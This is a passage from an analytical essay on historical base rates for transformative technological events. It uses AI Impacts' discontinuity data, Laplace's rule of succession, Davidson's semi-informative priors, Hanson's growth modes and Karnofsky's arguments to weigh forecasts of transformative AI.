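History can also help us estimate how often technologies improve suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for "discontinuities", or jumps in progress far above the earlier trend. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a single advance added 120 units, the jump would be 120 years.

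The researchers called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it was worth at least 100. They called it robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend and didn't depend on doubtful data or an arbitrary way of drawing the line. The investigation covered 21 areas of technology:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends investigated | 38 |
| Trends with at least one jump of ten years or more | 20 |
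| Trends with at least one jump of 100 years or more | 15 |
| Jumps of ten years or more | 88 |
| Jumps of 100 years or more | 39 |
| Separate events behind all these jumps | 63 |
| Events that caused a large, robust jump | 10 |

There are more jumps than events because the same event can appear in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that another five events caused robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years.

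AI Impacts' *Cases of discontinuous technological progress* lists the ten events with large, robust jumps. The earliest are the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), which was far taller than earlier structures; the SS Great Eastern (1858), an enormous ship; the transatlantic telegraphs (1858 and 1866); and the Paris Gun (1918), a German long-range gun. Telegraphs produced some of the largest jumps, because a short message could previously cross the Atlantic only by ship. AI Impacts' *Continuity of progress* (2020) reports one jump in message speed equal to 1,465 years of earlier progress.

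The researchers picked trends that they thought might contain large jumps, so their results give only a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar trends (AI Impacts, 2015). The measure produces very large numbers when earlier progress was slow. An advance of 20 units is a 20-year jump if the record had been rising by one unit a year, but a 200-year jump if it had been rising by one unit a decade.

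*A prior for technological discontinuities* reviews a broader sample of 50 technologies and identifies 12 (24%) that plausibly had a "big" discontinuity. AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in a similar share of its trends, 32%, but it used measured trends, whereas the 24% is based on quick judgements. Some of the 50 cases also depend on what one measures. For example, petroleum use took off after about 1850, but people's ability to light their homes may have improved much more smoothly. The paper suggests assuming that only a third of the 12 would pass a stricter test, which would leave 8% of the sample.

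Neither figure gives the chance of a jump in a particular year. Some of these trends cover centuries or millennia, so even a trend that contains a large jump usually went a very long time without one.

### Why jumps and transformations are different

A jump is an abrupt improvement in one measure, and that measure may not matter much to most people. The Pyramid of Djoser raised the record for building height, and the Paris Gun increased how far an army could fire a shell, but neither changed how most people lived. Even the transatlantic telegraph, which was very useful to governments and merchants, didn't set off a transformation comparable to the industrial revolution.

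An important technology can also arrive without causing a jump. Penicillin treats syphilis, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the trend of American syphilis deaths. New technologies often start out only slightly better than the old ones, or take time to reach the people who need them.

The industrial revolution would fail AI Impacts' test if the test were applied to British output per worker. Output per worker grew fastest in the 1830s, when it rose by about 15%. That much growth would have taken about 33 years at the pace of 1770–1800, so an average year in the 1830s brought a little over three years' worth of earlier progress. The test requires ten for even a moderate jump. The industrial revolution was enormous because growth accelerated in much of the economy and then continued, not because output jumped in any one year.

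AI Impacts excludes the invention of new kinds of products from its count of sudden changes. Such an invention takes the number in existence from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this measure, but AI Impacts argues that this first step rarely matters much in itself. If a new invention were immediately revolutionary, it should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people had already been improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

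The rarity of jumps is therefore evidence about how suddenly AI might improve at a particular task, while the rarity of transformative events is evidence about how often the economy and society change on the largest scale. AI could transform the world over several decades by improving smoothly, and a sudden improvement at one task could change little else.

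## What the rarity of past transformations implies

People have automated a great many tasks, but there have been only two transformative events. This seems to count against the view that automating one task is enough to transform the world. If many tasks were each sufficient, transformations should have been common.

The 24 general-purpose technologies that Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list give a rough measure of this argument's strength. Suppose none of them was enough to cause a transformative event by itself. If each had a 1 in 2 chance of being enough, the chance of all 24 falling short would be about 1 in 17 million. With a 1 in 10 chance each, it would be 8%, and with a 1 in 50 chance each, 62%. So technologies that are enough by themselves are very unlikely to be common, but they could easily exist and be rare.

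Most people who think automating one task would be enough for transformative AI mean only certain tasks. They usually name research and perhaps a handful of others, none of which machines had taken over in the past. The rarity of past transformations therefore refutes only the claim that automating any single task would be enough, which hardly anyone makes.

The rarity of past transformations also can't show which of the versions people actually hold is right. Rarity is evidence about how often transformations happen, but very different causes can produce the same low rate. In one hypothetical world, automating a single task is sufficient, but the task is so hard that people take 5,000 years on average to automate it. In another, a transformation requires automating five independent tasks, each of which takes about 2,200 years on average. If the yearly chance of automating each task is constant,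 automating all five also takes about 5,000 years on average. A historian could eventually tell the worlds apart, because the gaps between transformations would be more regular in the second one, but would need many more than two transformations to do so.

The same point holds for someone who starts out undecided between three hypotheses and gives each a one-third chance:

- Many tasks are sufficient and easy, which predicts a transformation every century.
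- A few tasks are sufficient and hard, which predicts one every 50 centuries.
- Many tasks are all required, which also predicts one every 50 centuries.

The hypothesis of many easy tasks predicts about 100 transformations over the past 100 centuries, while the other two hypotheses each predict two. Two occurred, which rules out the first hypothesis and raises the probability of each of the others to one-half. Because those two make the same prediction, the evidence doesn't favor either one.

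The two remaining hypotheses differ in what the rarity of past transformations implies about the future. If there is one hard task, the yearly chance of a transformation stays the same until somebody automates it. If five tasks are all required, the chance is almost zero at first and rises as people automate them. Once four are done, it is 1 in 2,200 a year, more than twice the long-run average. So if all five are required, a long period without a transformation is normal, even shortly before one happens.

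### Counting technologies with Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, works for any series of trials that can succeed or fail:

- chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any evidence, all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

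Here each major technology is a trial, which succeeds if the technology was enough to cause a transformative event by itself. If none of the 24 succeeded, the next has a 1 in 26 chance of succeeding. If that one fails too, the one after it has a 1 in 27 chance, and so on. The chance that the next ten all fail is 25/26 × 26/27 × … × 34/35, which simplifies to 25/35, or 71%. The chance that at least one of ten new capabilities would be enough by itself is therefore 29%.

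Someone might instead count two successes, such as the domestication of plants and the steam engine. That is generous to steam, which added almost nothing to British growth before 1830. The chance for the next technology is then 3 in 26, and the chance for at least one of the next ten is 65%. The results also depend on how long the list is:

| Technologies that were enough alone | Chance for the next one | Chance for at least one of the next ten |
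|---|---|---|
| 0 of 24 | 4% | 29% |
| 2 of 24 | 12% | 65% |
| 4 of 24 | 19% | 84% |
| 0 of 100 | 1% | 9% |
| 2 of 100 | 3% | 25% |

Even if each technology is unlikely to be transformative, there can be a substantial chance that at least one of several will be. This supports the view that automating one task is enough, provided that AI brings many new capabilities.

The calculation depends mainly on the assumption that AI capabilities resemble past technologies. If an AI system that does research differs in kind from a railway, the fact that railways did not transform the world by themselves is little evidence about what the system will do. The calculation also treats the ten capabilities as independent. If they would all succeed or fail together, the 29% falls to 4%.

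The 29% figure also has no time frame. Fourteen of the 24 technologies have appeared since the late 18th century, or about one every 18 years. At that pace, ten more would take about 180 years. The figure applies to the next decade or two only if AI produces major capabilities much faster than inventors have produced major technologies.

Finally, the estimate depends as much on the starting assumption as on the history. Laplace's rule gives the first technology an even chance of transforming the world, which is far too high. If the starting chance were 1 in 100, 24 failures would lower it to 1 in 124, and the chance that at least one of the next ten technologies would be transformative would be 7.5% instead of 29%.

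### Davidson's framework

Davidson faced this problem in 2021 when he tried to forecast AGI from historical comparisons alone. By AGI he means AI that can match people at virtually any cognitive task without costing more. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI yet. He asks what this person should expect.

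If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021, after 64 years of failure, and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But it also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Using months instead of years as trials would raise that 91% to 99%, even though the facts would be the same.

Davidson's solution is to replace the 2 in Laplace's formula with a number, *m*, that reflects how hard the project looked at the outset. After *N* failed years:

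- chance of success next year = 1 / (*N* + *m*)

The chance of success in the first year is 1/*m*, which he calls the first-trial probability. The chance of success within the first *m* − 1 years is 50%. If *m* is 300, for example, AGI has an even chance of arriving within 299 years of the start.

The formula also shows that the effect of past failures depends on the starting estimate. After 64 failed years, someone who began with Laplace's 1 in 2 must drop to 1 in 66, while someone who began with 1 in 300 drops only to 1 in 364. Decades of failure are therefore strong evidence against optimism about AGI, but they should barely change the view of someone who always thought it would be hard. Davidson concluded that the failures up to 2020 could not by themselves justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. A lower figure must have another basis, usually a very low first-trial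 probability.

Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson mostly sets it to 1, but he also considers 0.5 plausible, which would make each failed year count double.

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four groups of earlier projects and events:

| Comparison | Chance in the first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 for an optimist | Most |
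| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

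### Two limits on the yearly chance

The limit of 1/130 comes from the rarity of transformations. AGI would be one kind of transformative development, so its chance in a given year can't be higher than the chance of any transformative development. Davidson counts two such developments.

Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, so a 2% improvement in technology makes one twice as likely as a 1% improvement does. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's summary of the same work, puts the chance for 1957 between *n*/260 and *n*/80, where *n* is the number of past transformations and the range depends on how one measures past progress. In effect, all the technological progress in history adds up to between 80 and 260 years at the pace of 1957. With two past transformations, the chance for that year was between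 1/130 and 1/40. If every year counted equally, two transformations in 10,000 years would imply a chance of only 1 in 5,000 a year.

The limit of 1/130 is thus the strictest value in a wide range. The summary gives 1/100 or less. The limit also depends on the number of past transformations counted. One would give 1/260 to 1/80, and three would give about 1/87 to 1/27.

The limit of 1/100 comes from applying the same reasoning to everything that scientists are trying to build. Davidson supposes that scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. If each has a yearly chance *p* of arriving, the expected number is 10 × 10 × *p*, so *p* must be below 1/200.

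That is a limit on the chance in 2020, whereas his 1/100 applies to the first year of effort. After 64 years without success, a starting chance of 1/100 has fallen to 1/164, which implies about 0.6 new technologies in the decade. The figures therefore match only roughly, and only if researchers in the other fields have been trying for about as long as AI researchers have. Davidson's stricter version allows 0.25 technologies in the decade and gives 1/300, which fits slightly better. He puts very little weight on the exact numbers.

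The chance of AGI by 2036 was 9% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, 4% with 1/300, and 1.5% with 1/1,000. Davidson also counted trials by growth in the number of AI researchers and the computing power used to train AI. Both were growing fast, which raised his central figures to 8% and 15% respectively. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

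These dates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson left out everything known about what AI could do so that others could add it. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would by itself cut his 8% to 4.6%. Since then, AI systems have improved so much that their measured abilities are far better evidence about the next decade than the number of years researchers have tried and failed to build AGI. His method is still useful for working out what conclusions history alone can support.

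### When several goals must all be met

Davidson also considers a version in which AGI requires meeting several separate goals. Each goal has its own first-trial probability and its own series of failures, and AGI arrives when researchers have met every goal. He assumes that the goals are independent, so he can multiply their probabilities.

To make the comparison fair, he keeps the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort at about 25%. With one goal, this requires a first-trial probability of 1/300. With two, it requires 1/100 for each, because each then has about a 50% chance of success within 100 years, and half of a half is a quarter. The formula gives these results:

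| | One goal | Two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI within 10 years of effort | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Within 64 years, by the end of 2020 | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Within 80 years, by the end of 2036 | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| Within 100 years | 25% | 25% |
| By 2036, given no AGI by 2020 | 4.2% | 5.4% |

The last row follows from the rows for 2020 and 2036. With two goals, for example, the chance of AGI between those dates was 20.0% − 15.4% = 4.6%. Dividing by the 84.6% chance that it had not arrived by 2020 gives 5.4%.

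Requiring more goals makes early success much less likely but barely changes the forecast for 2036. Even with 100 goals, the forecast rises only to 6.9%. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/1,000 has a larger proportional effect, cutting the forecast to about a third of its original value. Davidson got similar results when researchers had to meet the goals in a fixed order. After about 50 years of effort, the yearly chance was within a factor of two of the chance with a single goal.

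The forecast barely changes because the calculation includes no information about how many goals researchers have already met. After 64 years, only one may be left. The result also depends on keeping the 25% fixed. Someone who thinks that more goals make AGI harder overall should lower that figure too, which would lower the forecast. Davidson notes that a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, combined with 100 goals and a fixed chance of success over 500 years, could make AGI by 2036 extremely unlikely. He thinks this position deserves some weight but not confidence.

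Knowing how many goals remain changes the forecast far more. Davidson illustrates this with Laplace's original starting chance of 1 in 2:

| Goals still unmet after 64 years | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

The bottom row would be the same if researchers had already met 997 of 1,000 goals, because under independence those successes are no evidence about the last three. Davidson takes this as a sign of how extreme the independence assumption is. If the same advances help with several goals, as they seem to for much desk work, the forecast falls less steeply.

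A long history without success is compatible with either view of whether transformative AI requires automating one task or many, and it leads to similar forecasts under both. To forecast a much later date because many tasks are all needed, a forecaster has to know that several tasks remain and that progress on other tasks won't help with them. That knowledge can come from evidence about robots or clinical trials, but not from the number of past transformations.

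### Choosing a clock

A base rate is a number of events divided by a number of opportunities. Opportunities could be years, people or units of technological progress, and the answer changes enormously with the choice:

| Way of counting | Chance per year | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two events in the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 150,000 | 0.07% |
| Two events in the last 10,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
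| One event in the last 300 years | 1 in 300 | 28% |
| Technological progress, Davidson's lower figure | 1 in 130 | 54% |
| Technological progress, Davidson's higher figure | 1 in 40 | 92% |

The last two rows assume that progress continues at the pace of 1957. All five rows give the chance of any transformative event, whether or not AI causes it.

Counting only the last 300 years is the hardest choice to defend, because the window seems just long enough to include the industrial revolution. A window that began in 1900 would contain no events. Counting every year since the origin of humans avoids this problem but gives a year when a few million foragers lived the same weight as a modern year. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that Davidson gives ancient years less weight for this reason. Otherwise, his method would make AGI as likely in any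 year of ancient history as today.

People are another possible unit. If each person has the same small chance per year of contributing to a transformation, then 8 billion people now create as many opportunities in one year as 4 million people did in 2,000 years. *The next technological revolution could come this century*, a short post on an online forum, uses this idea to justify a simple extrapolation. The agricultural revolution began about 2,900 centuries after the first *Homo sapiens* appeared. The industrial revolution began about 88 centuries after the agricultural revolution was complete in the region where it started, so the second wait was 33 times shorter than the first. If the next wait is shorter by the same factor, it will last 2.7 centuries, which puts the next revolution about 70 years from now. By the same method, that revolution would take about three years from start to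 finish, since the agricultural revolution took roughly 2,000 years in any one place and the industrial revolution took about 80 in Britain.

The post warns that two revolutions are too few to check, even by eye, whether the wait before each one shrinks by a constant factor. It recommends using the calculation only as a reason not to dismiss the possibility of another revolution this century. That caution is right, because the result depends heavily on when the first wait begins. If the first wait is counted from earlier humans, two million years ago, the same calculation would have put the next revolution less than 40 years after the industrial one.

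Technological progress seems the most sensible unit, because transformations plausibly come from new technology, but estimates based on it still have to fit what has happened since 1957. If the yearly chance of a transformative event had been 1 in 40 from then on, the chance of reaching the end of 2025 without one would have been only 17%. With a yearly chance of 1 in 130, it would have been 59%. The last seven decades are therefore mild evidence for Davidson's lower figure over his higher one, though the lower figure still gives about an even chance of a transformation within a century.

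### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) measured time by the growth of the economy. He combined estimates of world output from two million years ago to the present, relying on population estimates for the distant past. He then looked for long periods in which output doubled at a steady rate, which he calls growth modes.

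To join the modes, he used the kind of formula that Aghion and colleagues use to combine tasks. Its exponent, which sets how sharply the new mode takes over from the old one, came out at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at only 0.094 for industry, whose transition has been much more gradual. This is the version of the model he prefers:

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Start of dominance | Doublings of output |
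|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Output doubled about 250 times as fast in the farming mode as in the hunting mode, and about 140 times as fast in the industrial mode as in the farming mode. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the world economy will double every one to two weeks. Hanson also calculated that if industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would arrive in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he wrote. A simpler model, which adds the modes together, gave dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066.

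Hanson presented this only as a possibility. His estimated doubling time also differed between drafts, with the May 2000 version measuring it in weeks and the December version in days.

His account of why modes are so rare is more useful here than his dates. He argues that of the thousands of large changes in the world economy, only a handful were fundamental. The others either didn't matter much or were part of the growth the existing mode would have produced anyway. On this account, electricity and computers were how the industrial mode kept going, so they did not speed up long-run growth.

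Hanson suggests that a faster mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy might have more chances to discover one. In either case, the thousands of years before each transition did not all offer an equal chance of one. Under either explanation, a new mode could still start with one invention or with many. Hanson also suggests that the industrial mode may have depended on networks of specialists spreading knowledge. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, close to the rate at which world output was doubling when he wrote, but he says that this coincidence supports the idea only weakly.

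The model overestimates recent growth. It makes the old and new parts of the economy equally important in 2020, which implies that world output was then growing by about 5.5% a year, but the actual rate has been closer to 3%. Hanson's fitted curves miss the data by less than 2% on average, but a commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objects that Hanson and nearly everyone else in this field never tested the fit systematically. The commenter makes an exception for Kremer's 1993 work on population, which states and checks its statistical assumptions.

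There is also a more general case for expecting growth to speed up again. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth points out that growth has increased greatly over history, even if no one fully understands why. It concludes that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase. That seems right, but an increase can be possible without being likely in a particular century.

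### Whether AI belongs with earlier technologies

People who think automating one task is enough can reply that the past failures are the wrong comparison, because earlier machines couldn't do research. Our World in Data makes a similar argument, based on the claim that intelligence is the main driver of innovation.

This reply has some historical support, because both past transformations also sped up innovation. Farming supported many more people, who could make and share more discoveries. The industrial revolution brought what Crafts calls a new method of invention. If faster innovation is what sets transformations apart, automated research resembles them more than it resembles the railway.

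However, writing, printing and computers also sped up innovation, and none of them caused a transformation by itself. Suppose we count six advances that made innovation easier: farming, writing, printing, systematic invention, computers and the internet. If two of them led to transformations, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 3 in 8 chance. That is about three times the 3 in 26 for technologies in general, but we drew up the list already knowing the results. Adding the telescope, the university and the scientific journal would reduce the chance to 3 in 11.

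None of these advances automated research completely, since people still had to think of the questions and interpret the answers. A defender of the view can therefore say that automated research has never been tried. If so, history can't count for or against the view, and the case for it depends on the arguments about feedback loops and bottlenecks.

The all-are-needed view offers a separate reason to reject the count of failures. Roots of Progress' *The flywheel* describes how earlier advances helped make the industrial revolution possible. Better ships made foreign trade possible, trade made London grow, and London drew workers from farms that had become more productive. Printing helped create the scientific culture that was well under way by 1600. If this is right, it is misleading to count printing and the three-masted ship as technologies that failed to transform the world, because they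 were among several things that had to be in place first.

The list of 24 technologies therefore fits both accounts. The technologies could be 24 attempts, almost all of which failed, or parts that people assembled over centuries. Choosing between these accounts requires evidence about how the technologies depended on one another, which a count of transformations does not provide.

Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Suppose transformations happen at random. If a period like the last 10,000 years contained seven on average, there would still be a 3% chance of seeing two or fewer. If it contained a quarter of one on average, there would be almost a 3% chance of seeing two or more. Both possibilities are unlikely but not absurd, and the first rate is 28 times the second. This uncertainty adds to the uncertainty about which clock to use.

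### The claim to live at an exceptional time

Some sceptics object to any forecast of transformative AI this century, whichever tasks it would take. There have been a great many centuries, so a claim that ours is exceptional needs very strong evidence. The philosopher William MacAskill argues along these lines in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*

Karnofsky sets out and answers a version of the objection in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all. The chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important would therefore be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky, by contrast, put the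 chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%.

He replies that this century is not a random one. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive now are among the earliest, and early centuries could shape everything that follows. For most of the past, populations were tiny and technology hardly advanced. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined. It can't keep growing at its current rate for more than about 80 more centuries, so the present period must be unusual.

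Karnofsky then offers a different starting point. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, the chance of it happening in any one of those centuries is about 1 in 1,000. He accepts that this is still roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate and that the evidence about AI has to make up the difference.

His reply works against the most extreme form of the objection, but much of it depends on how long civilisation will last, which nobody knows. The objection is also much weaker against the claim that a transformative event will happen this century, because transformations can happen repeatedly, while only one century can be the most important. Two transformations in the last 100 centuries give a starting chance of 1 in 50, before adjusting for faster technological progress.

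Karnofsky compares his own forecasts with Davidson's. His are for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, while Davidson's are for AGI, which would include that ability:

| Date | Davidson, AGI | Karnofsky, AI that automates research |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 8% | More than 10% |
| By 2060 | 13% | About 50% |
| By 2100 | 20% | About 67% |

He describes Davidson's figures as not much lower than his own. That is fair for 2036 but understates the gap for 2060, where his own figure is almost four times Davidson's. Part of the gap may be due to the different milestones they forecast, since AI might automate research before it can do every other cognitive task.

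The gap also shows how much the starting probability matters. Moving from Davidson's 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds requires evidence about AI that is eight times as likely if such AI is coming this century as if it isn't. Moving from a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is the most important century to Karnofsky's 15% requires evidence that is about 180 times as likely if it is the most important century as if it isn't.
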